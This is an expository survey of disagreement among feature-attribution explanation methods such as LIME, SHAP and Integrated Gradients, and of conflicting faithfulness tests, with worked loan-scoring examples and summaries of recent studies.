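Krishna and colleagues used six methods to explain a neural network's predictions about defendants. Of the 15 possible pairs of methods, 14 ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but it means little here because the comparison covered the top five of only seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71 per cent of their features on average. The paper treats anything below 75 per cent as real disagreement, a threshold barely above chance.

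The methods disagreed as much or more on the credit data, and even more on text. When they ranked the top 11 words in a news sentence, about a quarter of its length, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Two random lists would score about 0.02.

On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored regions and agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. That figure probably overstates the conflict, because neighbouring pixels often look alike and how they rank against each other doesn't matter.

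### How data scientists chose

In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. Thirteen were academics and twelve worked in industry. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews, so the two groups of 25 are not independent. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts, and each pair explained why the neural network had rated a defendant as high risk.

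In 68 per cent of the answers, participants said that the charts mostly or completely disagreed. Krishna and colleagues chose the cases themselves, so this figure does not estimate how often methods disagree in practice. In the main text, they report choosing cases with high disagreement, but in an appendix they report choosing cases that maximised the rank correlation, which would mean high agreement.

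When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67 per cent of the time and Gradient × Input 7 per cent of the time. In 38 per cent of cases they answered "it depends". Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- 33 per cent preferred a method for its theory, its stability or the date of its paper. One participant considered Integrated Gradients "more rigorous" than SmoothGrad.
- 32 per cent chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, for example because it gave weight to the number of earlier crimes.
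- 23 per cent said that LIME and SHAP were better for tables, often without any further reason.

None of these reasons involves checking an explanation against the model. Relying on intuition is especially risky when the purpose is to find faults. One participant remarked that Gradient × Input had shown only age and race as influential, which could be a sign of bias in the data. If a model relies on race, a person who picks the more sensible-looking chart will miss it.

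Krishna and colleagues also asked participants whether they met disagreements between methods in their daily work, and 14 of the 19 who answered had. Seven of the 14 chose between methods using personal rules of thumb, such as how easy a method was to implement or how good its documentation was. Five had no clear way of deciding, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent rely on ad hoc rules or are uncertain, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

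### Different questions and different neighbourhoods

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The lender's formula from the earlier example, 0.4 × income + 0.3 × credit history + 0.2 × savings + 0.1 × account age, is simple enough to calculate every score exactly:

| Feature | Her value | Vanilla Gradient, SmoothGrad | Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients from zero | Shapley value against average applicants |
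|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Credit history | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.27 | +0.12 |
| Savings | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Account age | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

The gradient measures how fast the applicant's score would rise if a feature improved, and by that measure income ranks first. Gradient × Input divides up her score of 0.56, and the largest share, 0.27, comes from her credit history. Shapley values divide up the difference between her score and the average applicant's, so her savings count against her even though more savings would help. The same grouping appeared in Krishna and colleagues' tests on tabular data. Vanilla Gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs did not agree well with each other.

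Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju later gave a more general explanation, which Krishna and colleagues summarise. The three argue that all these methods fit a linear approximation to the model near the case being explained. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they cover and how they measure the error of the fit.

Suppose a model gives a repayment estimate of 80 per cent to everyone who owes less than £10,000 and 40 per cent to everyone who owes more, and an applicant owes £12,000. If a method fits a line only to debts within £1,000 of hers, the estimate never changes, so the line is flat and debt gets a score of zero. If it fits a line to debts from £7,000 to £17,000, the line slopes steeply downwards and debt gets a large negative score. The flat line correctly predicts that repaying £500 will not help her, but it wrongly predicts the same for repaying £3,000, which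 would raise her estimate to 80 per cent. The sloping line wrongly predicts a small improvement from repaying £500. A method that fits only one of these lines therefore cannot be best for every purpose.

Changing the baseline has a similar effect. The applicant's income went from a score of zero to the main reason against her once she was compared with approved applicants. Methods also divide credit differently when features interact, as CIU and Shapley values did for the applicant with both a guarantor and collateral.

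Sampling noise causes some disagreements, including those between two runs of the same method. It can't explain much of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues found, because they increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing significantly. For tabular data, this took 2,000 samples per explanation.

When features are correlated, some versions of the Shapley value give a postcode credit for what it reveals about income, while others do not. Correlation can also affect which features a model learns to rely on. If income and tax paid carry almost the same information, one model may rely on income and another on tax paid, and both may predict repayment equally well.

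### Similar accuracy, different explanations

Researchers call this last situation the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, looked for it in networks that predict how authentic people will find an AI-generated image. Their data were 1,367 images and ratings from 25 people. They took six already trained image networks with different architectures (internal designs), left the trained layers unchanged, and trained a small final part to predict the ratings. They did this ten times for each architecture, varying the random starting values and how the images were split into training and test sets.

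They then made heatmaps of the image areas that raised or lowered the predicted rating. The ten versions of each architecture gave similar maps. Their average correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM, a gradient method that works on a network's inner layers, and from 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME. Correlations between architectures were low to moderate for Grad-CAM and mostly low for LIME. A third method, which covers patches of the image and records how the prediction changes, gave correlations near zero, except for 0.35 between two closely related networks, VGG16 and VGG19.

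The contrast is probably larger than it would be with fully retrained networks, because all ten versions of an architecture shared the same fixed layers, which made similar maps more likely. The six architectures also differed in accuracy, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.63 between their predictions and the human ratings. The VGG networks seem to have predicted image quality instead of authenticity. The two ratings are closely related, and once Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for quality, the VGG predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity.

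Two other networks, Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, make a fairer comparison because their correlations with the ratings were almost the same, at 0.62 and 0.63. With quality removed, the correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.16, so even networks with nearly equal accuracy had not learned quite the same thing.

These conflicts arise when one method explains several models, so every explanation may be true of its own model. Krishna and colleagues instead studied several methods explaining one model. A refused applicant could receive a faithful explanation that cites her income, while an equally accurate model at another bank would have refused her because of the tax she paid. Neither explanation would show what makes people repay loans. Similarly, Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that a network that predicts people's ratings well is weak evidence about which parts of an image people look at.

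Methods that trace a prediction to training examples, instead of input features, face a similar problem. They estimate how the prediction would change if the developer had left certain examples out of the training data. Most of them approximate this change instead of retraining the model, and different approximations can single out different examples. The direct check is to remove the examples and retrain. If a method finds that ten past loans lowered an applicant's estimate by three percentage points, a model trained without those loans should give her an estimate about three points higher. One retraining is not enough, because training usually involves random choices and the estimate may move by three points anyway. The tester has to retrain several times, both with and without the ten loans, and compare the averages. For large models, this often takes too much computation.

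### Averaging the explanations

One response to disagreement is to combine the scores. *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, Pirie's 2025 summary of his doctoral research, presents AGREE, which takes a weighted average of several explanations and gives more weight to robust explanation methods. To measure robustness, AGREE alters the case step by step towards another case of the same class and checks whether the explanation changes in line with the input.

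Pirie judged the results by infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict the model's response to altered inputs. The weighted average and the plain average did best, ahead of the median and of picking the most robust explanation. The weights therefore seem to add little, although Pirie gives no figures in the summary.

Averaging succeeds partly because infidelity is a squared error, and the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. The plain average therefore always does at least as well as the methods in the group do on average, even if all of them are poor, but it may do worse than the best one.

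An average also makes no sense when the methods measure different things. In the lender's formula, the applicant's savings get a score of 0.20 from Vanilla Gradient and −0.06 from Shapley value. The average, 0.07, measures neither how much extra savings would help her nor how she compares with other applicants.

Re Depaolini and Hasson instead averaged the predictions of all 60 of their trained networks and then explained the combined model. Its predictions correlated at 0.73 with the human ratings, higher than those of any single architecture, and the explanation described the model that had made the prediction. But the patch-covering method took several hours per image. LIME was faster, though its maps of the combined model had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6 with the maps that took longer to compute.

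### How much agreement proves

Another response is to trust only what several methods agree on. Pirie describes a proposal by Roy and colleagues to report only the top features to which the methods give the same sign. He also describes a proposal by Schwarzschild and colleagues to penalize disagreement between explanations during training. This may make the model easier to explain, but when a developer has trained a model to produce agreement, that agreement is poor evidence that the explanations are true.

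*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) makes the philosophical case for agreement between explanation methods. Scientists are more confident in a result when several methods with different weaknesses produce it, because an error peculiar to one method is unlikely to appear in the others. Schuster and Boge apply this reasoning to explanations, which usually have no known right answer to check against.

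The argument depends on the methods making different errors. Suppose a model has ten features, and each of two methods ranks the wrong one as most influential in 20 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong features, both will rank the same wrong feature first in only about 0.4 per cent of cases. Both will be right in 64 per cent, so when they agree, they are right more than 99 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, they agree every time but are right in only 80 per cent of cases, so the second method adds no information.

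Many influence methods work in similar ways. LIME and Kernel SHAP both switch features on and off and fit a linear model to the results, so their close agreement on photographs is weak evidence that either is faithful. The attack by Slack and colleagues also fooled both LIME and SHAP. Agreement between Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad is even less informative, because SmoothGrad is an average of gradients.

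Schuster and Boge recognise that several methods can agree and all be wrong, and they set conditions. The methods must have the same goal, and their explanations of one prediction z must be close:

d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε

Here X(z) and X̂(z) are the two explanations, φ converts one into the format of the other, d measures the distance between them, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as agreement. The methods must also give different explanations for clearly different predictions, because otherwise they may agree regardless of what the model does.

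Before anyone compares methods, each one must give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. Schuster and Boge cite tests in which several kinds of heatmap looked much the same for a trained network as for one with random weights. Two such methods could agree on every image without reflecting anything the network had learned.

These conditions exclude some worthless agreement, but someone still has to choose d and ε. With a threshold of 0.75, the two lists of reasons for the refused loan agree on features (0.8) but disagree on signed ranks (0.2). Schuster and Boge offer no new data, and they accept that consistent explanations can still be incorrect. They leave open how often explanations that meet their conditions are correct. Researchers could test this on models whose correct explanation they know.

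### Choosing by purpose

Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, start from who needs the explanation and what for. They name six qualities an explanation should have: faithfulness, robustness, intuitiveness (lay people can understand it), verifiability (an expert can compare it with existing knowledge), actionability (it suggests what to change) and scalability (it takes a reasonable time to compute for a large model). They then link these qualities to the areas that the European Union's AI Act treats as high-risk.

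Faithfulness matters in every case. For decisions about access to loans or jobs, verifiability and actionability also matter, and a person who wants to change the decision also needs intuitiveness and actionability. A school considering cheating-detection software should look for intuitiveness, because the software watches students, and for robustness and verifiability, because the school wants to compare the software's decisions with its own experience.

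The scheme is a proposal illustrated with examples, and it does not settle disagreements by itself, because two methods can both give intuitive, actionable explanations that contradict each other. Asking a precise question narrows the choice further. If the refused applicant wants to know why she did worse than the people who got loans, the lender can use Shapley values with approved applicants as the baseline. If she wants to know which feature could raise her score most, the lender can use CIU. If she asks whether repaying £3,000 would help, the lender can run the model again with the smaller debt and doesn't need an influence method.

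Krishna and colleagues report that Han and colleagues also advise starting with the purpose. The user should decide which range of inputs matters, then pick the method that approximates the model most accurately over that range. A developer can measure this criterion, unlike a preference for newer papers.

A lender should choose its influence method before it sees the explanations. Pirie describes a study by Brughmans and colleagues of counterfactual explanations, which name a small change that would have reversed a decision. They compared 12 methods on 40 data sets and found enough disagreement for a company to hide a biased decision by selecting a favourable explanation. A lender could do the same with influence scores by running six common methods on every refusal and sending the applicant whichever chart leaves out her postcode.

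## How is faithfulness tested, and why do the tests disagree?

A lender that wants to choose an influence method before it sees any explanations has to measure how faithful each method is. Testers usually do this with a perturbation test. They change some of an applicant's features, rerun the model and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If the explanation lists debt as the main reason, changing the debt should affect the output more than changing the postcode. The model stays the same, and testers don't need to know the right explanation.

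Researchers have turned this idea into many formulas. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of influence methods, points out that the formulas are not equivalent. An explanation can score well on one formula and badly on another.

### The main tests

Some tests apply to influence scores, and others apply to a rationale, which is a set of features offered as the reason for a prediction. A tester can turn scores into a rationale by taking the k highest-scoring features.

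Infidelity is the measure that Pirie used to judge averaged explanations. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, define it as the average squared gap between the change that the scores predict and the change that occurs:

infidelity = average of ( Σ φᵢ × Iᵢ − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) )²

Here s is the model's output, x is the applicant's data, φᵢ is the score of feature i, and Iᵢ is the amount by which the tester lowers that feature. The average covers all the changes the tester chooses to try, and a lower value means a more faithful explanation.

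In the formula, each score is a rate. In the lender's weighted sum from earlier, Vanilla Gradient gives income a score of 0.40, which correctly predicts that lowering income by 0.1 lowers the applicant's score by 0.04. Her Shapley value for income, measured against average applicants, is 0. As a rate, 0 predicts no change, so it counts as an error under infidelity even though the Shapley value is exact. A related test, faithfulness correlation, checks only whether sets of features with larger total scores cause larger changes, so doubling every score changes the infidelity but not the correlation.

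Another test checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods pass automatically if they guarantee this sum. Both of the applicant's columns of Shapley values would pass, although the main adverse reason is a different feature in each.

For rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text data sets, propose two measures. If R is the rationale,

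comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's output drops when the tester removes the rationale. Higher is better, because a large drop means the model relied on those features. Sufficiency is how much the output drops when the tester keeps only the rationale. Lower is better, because a small drop means the rationale could support the prediction by itself.

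A rationale that lists every feature scores very well on both measures but explains nothing, so its length has to be limited. DeYoung and colleagues set it to the average length of the passages that people had marked as evidence. They also averaged the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

Deletion and insertion curves cover every length. For a deletion curve, the tester removes features from the highest-scoring to the lowest and plots the output after each step. A small area under the curve is good because it means the output fell early. For an insertion curve, the tester starts from an empty input, such as a blurred photograph, and restores the features in the same order, and a large area is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

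### Two tests, two winners

Suppose a model estimates repayment as

s = 0.6 × max(a, b) + 0.3 × c

where a stands for a guarantor, b for collateral and c for a steady job. Each is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. The model gives credit for a guarantor or collateral but nothing extra for having both. An applicant with all three gets 0.9, and removing a feature sets it to 0.

| Rationale | Output without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Output with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
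|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| {c} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| {a, b} | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| {a, c} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

The guarantor is a better explanation than the job by sufficiency, but a worse one by comprehensiveness. Both calculations are correct. The guarantor alone supports two-thirds of the estimate, but removing it has no effect because the applicant also has collateral. The job contributes less, but removing it lowers the estimate because nothing can replace it. The two measures still disagree when the explanation can include two features, since {a, b} has the best comprehensiveness and {a, c} the best sufficiency.

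The insertion and deletion curves conflict even more sharply. If an explanation ranks the features a, c, b, the insertion curve runs 0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and averages 0.6, the highest and therefore best average any order can reach. The deletion curve runs 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0 and also averages 0.6, which is the worst possible result because lower is better for deletion. Subtracting one average from the other gives zero for every order, so the combined score cannot distinguish between orders.

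Infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, depending on which changes the tester tries. The Shapley values here are 0.3 for each feature, while a method that removes one feature at a time gives 0, 0 and 0.3. If the tester also removes one feature at a time, the second set of scores does better, with an infidelity of 0 against 0.06 for the Shapley values. If the tester removes all seven possible combinations of features, the Shapley values do better, with 0.05 against 0.10.

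Real models produce such reversals too. DeYoung and colleagues tested a network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. They compared scores based on gradients with scores based on attention, the weights the network uses to combine words. The gradient scores were better on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097). The gaps are small, and LIME beat both methods on both measures. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, gradient scores did better than randomly chosen words on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, though that model was poor at the task.

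### The choices behind a test

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe every test of this kind by three choices:

- which altered inputs the tester compares with the original;
- what response from the model counts as success;
- how the tester combines the results into one number.

In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is

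Faith(e) = A[ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

where ν selects the comparisons ω, ℓ grades the model's response to each one, and A combines the grades. For infidelity, ν is the tester's set of changes, ℓ is the squared error with a minus sign (so that higher is better), and A is the mean.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in this form, without changing how each one ranks explanations, and sorted them into three families.

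| Family | Test | Altered input | Success | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Any changes the tester chooses | The scores predict the change in output | Mean |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced, all of one size | Sets with higher total scores lower the output more | Correlation |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | The output falls | One comparison |
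| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | Top features replaced step by step | The output falls early | Mean over the steps |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Top features disturbed at random | The output changes in either direction | Mean |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | The output stays high | One comparison |
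| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | Top features restored step by step | The output rises early | Mean over the steps |
| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | All other features disturbed at random | The output stays the same | Mean |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC use the same definition of success and differ only in their comparisons. PGI differs from both because it ignores whether the output rises or falls. If disturbing the top features raises the output by 0.2, that counts as a success under PGI but a failure under comprehensiveness.

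Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict in a well-behaved model. They construct a model with four yes-or-no features in which adding a feature never lowers the output. They give three explanations of a single prediction, and each test ranks a different one first.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of such conflicts. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, share one idea but fill in its details differently, or measure the same quantity with instruments that make different errors. They think the second is the best account. All eight tests assess an explanation by how the model's outputs respond, so they share a standard of accuracy. But nobody can check whether an explanation is accurate without knowing exactly what it means, and a rationale leaves that unclear. "Guarantor" could mean that the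 estimate depends on the guarantor, which is false in the example above, or that a guarantor is enough for a high estimate, which is true. On this view, faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, and the purpose of the explanation has to complete it, as they try to show with American notices of credit refusal.

The guarantor example is enough to establish the point about unstated claims. The eight rewritten tests add less support. The scheme allows only tests that work from the model's outputs, so it excludes any test of whether the model's internal computation used the named features, a rival idea of faithfulness that Shanklin and colleagues themselves mention. They also argue that the tests can't be imperfect instruments for one quantity, because each formula defines a different quantity. But mercury and electrical thermometers are both imperfect instruments for temperature, even though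 one measures expansion and the other resistance. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to influence scores and rationales.

### Are the tests reliable?

Others take the disagreement as a sign that the tests don't work. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who concluded that some tests "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrowed its approach from psychological testing. Psychologists can't observe a trait such as intelligence directly, but they can check whether a test of it gives consistent results. A valid test must be consistent, but consistency doesn't guarantee that it measures the right thing. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) makes the same point and reuses two of the 2019 paper's checks.

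Tomsett and colleagues trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They made heatmaps for 10,000 photographs with four influence methods, and added a fifth set from an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network. They then scored the heatmaps with AOPC and a version of faithfulness correlation that changes one pixel at a time.

They first checked whether a test ranks the methods in the same order on every photograph. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if the order never changes and 0 if it is random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any version of any test was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Faithfulness correlation never exceeded 0.18. The average scores looked very precise because there were so many photographs, but they were little help in predicting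 which heatmap would score best on the next photograph.

However, a low alpha has two possible causes. The test may be noisy, or one method may be more faithful on frogs and another on trucks, in which case even a perfect test would rank the methods differently from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores depended on the class of the image, but they could not separate the two causes without knowing the correct heatmaps.

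Their comparison between tests is harder to explain away. One version of AOPC removes the most relevant pixels first, which should lower the model's output quickly, and the other removes the least relevant first, which should lower it slowly. The two versions ranked the methods in opposite orders. The edge detector ranked highest when the least relevant pixels were removed first, even though its explanations have no connection to the model, so that version measures something besides faithfulness.

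Tomsett and colleagues identify two likely reasons. First, the edge detector gives low relevance to large areas of plain colour, and replacing such pixels with an average colour destroys little information. Second, Gradient × Input and SHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class. The tester removed the most negative pixels first, as the least relevant ones, although a large negative score is meant to indicate strong influence. This second fault fits Shanklin and colleagues' account, because the tester took the scores to mean something they did not. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one task, and they present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

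Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, carried out a similar comparison on tabular data at the American bank Capital One. They used five data sets, including the German credit applicants. For each neural network they produced 39 sets of explanations from three influence methods with four baselines each, plus random scores, all repeated three times. They ranked these with three measures:

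- PGI;
- ablation, which replaces features in order of importance across many cases and records how much the model's performance falls;
- bottleneck distance, which compares the overall shape of one method's explanations with the shape of the others'.

PGI and ablation produced the same three best explanations, in the same order, on all five data sets, although Barr and colleagues conclude that there is little consensus. The full rankings from these two perturbation tests did diverge, so their agreement is clearest for the explanations at the top. Only bottleneck distance produced a different top three. It scores explanations by how closely they resemble the others, not by how the model responds to altered inputs, so if most of the candidates are poor it will probably select a poor one, as Barr and colleagues acknowledge.

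Another of their experiments is stronger evidence against PGI. They took the exact explanations of a simple model and made them steadily worse by shuffling a growing share of them among the cases. The ablation score tracked the decline. Bottleneck distance barely changed until they had shuffled more than half, and PGI didn't decline consistently. This may again be partly because the explanations and PGI measure different things. The exact explanations gave each feature its weight times its value, but PGI adds random noise, and the effect of noise in such a model depends mainly on the weight.

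PGI also depends on settings that have no theoretical justification, so a tester who chooses them after seeing the results can choose which explanation scores best. On a data set of spam emails, one baseline for Integrated Gradients scored best when the tester disturbed up to 11 features, a second from 12 to 41, and a third beyond that. With one type of noise, random scores ranked above explanations that used the third baseline. For a loan application, the tester must also decide how much noise in someone's income is equivalent to changing the type of housing, which has no natural answer.

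### Inputs the model never saw

Perturbation tests, like CIU, LIME and Shapley values, often run the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as a photograph with scattered grey pixels. If the output falls, the tester can't tell whether the removed feature was important or the new input was just unusual. Akter and colleagues, who work with tumour images, therefore treat perturbation tests as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, not as a final measure (*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, 2026).

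DeYoung and colleagues' results contain a possible example. On the questions about Wikipedia, the model's confidence in its answer was 0.154 higher with only the words LIME had selected than with the full passage. The other words may have been evidence against the answer. But the confidence may also have risen because a handful of isolated words is unlike any passage a person would write.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how far this problem extends. They tested more than 15 influence methods on ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, and replaced pixels in 11 ways, including noise, single colours and shuffled patches. They judged how unusual an altered image was by its distance from the nearest ordinary image in the network's internal representation.

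On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. This is because an insertion curve starts with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, whereas a deletion curve starts with the real photograph, when the output can drop the most.

The ranking of methods by insertion hardly changed when Picard and colleagues changed the replacement. They explain that the methods that make the strange starting image recognisable in the fewest steps score best, whatever that image was made of. The stable ranking may therefore reflect a fault shared by all versions of the test, rather than the reliability Tomsett and colleagues were seeking.

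One remedy is to remove the features from the training data too and retrain the model, so that it has been trained on inputs like the altered ones. The best-known version is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). Tomsett and colleagues left it out because it requires a lot of computation and can assess only a method as a whole, not a single explanation. Another drawback for the refused applicant is that the retrained model is not the one that refused her.

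Some methods for explaining language models concentrate their scores on a few words, while others spread them widely. A test that removes text according to these scores may remove much more information for one method than for another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this penalises some methods unfairly, and adjusts the results for how much information the test is expected to remove for each method.

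### How the replacement value picks the winner

The tester has to put something in place of a removed feature, and that choice can decide which method wins even on a model that anyone can read. The lender's weighted sum gave one applicant a score of 0.56. Gradient × Input ranks her features, from the one that raised her score most, as credit history, income, account age and savings. Shapley values against approved applicants rank them as credit history, account age, savings and income. A deletion curve for each order, averaged over its five points, gives these results:

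| Explanation | Removed features become 0 | Removed features take approved applicants' average values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.196 | 0.624 |
| Shapley values against approved applicants | 0.258 | 0.592 |

Lower is better, so Gradient × Input scores better on the first test and the Shapley values on the second. Both explanations are exact, but each scores better when the test's replacement matches its baseline.

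Picard and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for weighted sums. If the tester replaces features with zero, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients are among the best possible methods on deletion. If the tester adds uniform noise instead, Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad are the best. On ResNet50, the deletion rankings depended so much on the replacement that a researcher could choose one to favour a particular method. Tomsett and colleagues also found that the ranking depended on the replacement in their much smaller network. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, Gradient × Input ranked first with the average colour and SHAP ranked first with random colours.

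Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, report a more reassuring result. They compared ten methods and found consistent trends whether they replaced pixels with black, blur or noise. However, they used four new tests of their own, and broad trends can persist while individual methods change places. One of their tests addresses a question that the usual ones neglect, namely why the model chose class B over class A. The tester removes the regions that supposedly favour B and measures the area under

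f_A − f_B

where f_A and f_B are the model's probabilities for the two classes. A large area means that those regions really did separate B from A. Insertion and deletion follow only one class, so they can't detect whether a heatmap for "husky" would serve equally well for another breed of dog.

None of the pixel replacements that Picard and colleagues tried removed information thoroughly while keeping the image realistic. Those that removed the most information also produced the strangest images. The network confidently recognised objects even in most images made up entirely of replacement pixels. An image generator can fill the gap more naturally, but it may restore the evidence that was removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generator that fills in the removed background will probably add more snow.

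Their own solution is to compute an image that leaves a network's final layer with no information. This image removed more information than the usual replacements while staying closer to normal images. But each network needs its own image, and the search isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the replacement is part of the question or part of the measuring instrument. The answer seems to depend on the data. For a loan applicant, the replacement is part of the question, as the baseline is for Shapley values. But for a photo of a frog, nobody wants to know how the network's output differs from its output for the same frog with grey specks, so when grey pixels and random colours produce different winners, the difference is measurement error.

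For loan decisions, the tester should therefore choose the replacement based on the applicant's question and settle on it before comparing methods. For photographs, it makes more sense to repeat the test with several replacements, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does with two, and distrust any ranking that changes. The insertion results show that a ranking can stay the same across replacements and still be wrong. To detect that error, the tester needs a model whose correct explanations are already known.

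## Can an explanation be validated when nobody knows the right answer?

People usually ask for an explanation because they can't see how the model produced its output, so they have no correct explanation to check the answer against. If the lender knew exactly how its model arrived at 42 per cent for the refused applicant, it would tell her and would not need LIME or SHAP. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* that an input can also have more than one correct explanation, for example when either of two parts of a photograph would support the prediction by itself.

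Some researchers therefore build data or models for which they know the right answer, and others test properties that any correct explanation should have.

### True of the model or true of the world

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth: the features that change the model's output, whether or not the model has learned anything sensible, and the features that determine the outcome in the world.

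A model might detect pneumonia on X-rays by looking for a watermark, because the hospital that prints the watermark treats sicker patients. An accurate heatmap of this model would highlight the watermark, but a radiologist would expect it to highlight the lungs. If a tester scores heatmaps by comparing them with areas that radiologists have marked, a method that reveals this fault will score worse than one that highlights the lungs and misses it.

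Comparing explanations with expert opinion tests the explanation and the model together. Experts may also reject a correct explanation because the model has found a pattern nobody knew about, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI needs formalization*.

### Artificial birds and artificial tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues test whether explanations are true of the model. They start from FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated bird pictures by Hesse and colleagues. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body, and the combination of parts determines its species. To find out how much the wings matter, the tester deletes them, which reveals the background behind them, and runs the model again:

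importance of the wings = f(bird) − f(bird without wings)

The background is known and the training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is a familiar kind of input. This avoids the main fault that Picard and colleagues found in insertion tests.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted the idea to images, time series and tables. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then made a time series from each silhouette by tracing its outline and recording the distance from the centre at up to 1,251 points. For tables, they trained a network on three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A feature's importance is how much the output falls when that feature drops by one step.

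The table gives the average similarity to these answers for six of the nine methods tested, where 1 is a perfect match. RISE hides random parts of the input and records the output, and LORE derives scores from a small decision tree fitted near the case.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
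| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | 0.784 |

No method did well on every kind of data. On the silhouettes, the ranking also depended on the measure. LIME had the lowest similarity but best distinguished relevant places from random ones (0.932, where 0.5 is chance), largely because it scores whole regions and so separates the bird from the background.

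The near-perfect result for Vanilla Gradient on tables is less impressive than it looks, because the supposed right answer is the change in output over a very small step, which is almost the definition of the gradient. The lender's weighted sum from earlier shows how this affects the other methods. Lowering each of the applicant's features by 0.01 lowers her score by 0.004 for income, 0.003 for credit history, 0.002 for savings and 0.001 for account age. If we ignore signs and scale each set of values to add up to 1, Vanilla Gradient matches these proportions exactly, for a similarity of 1. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gets 0.82 and her Shapley values against average applicants get 0.50, although both are calculated exactly.

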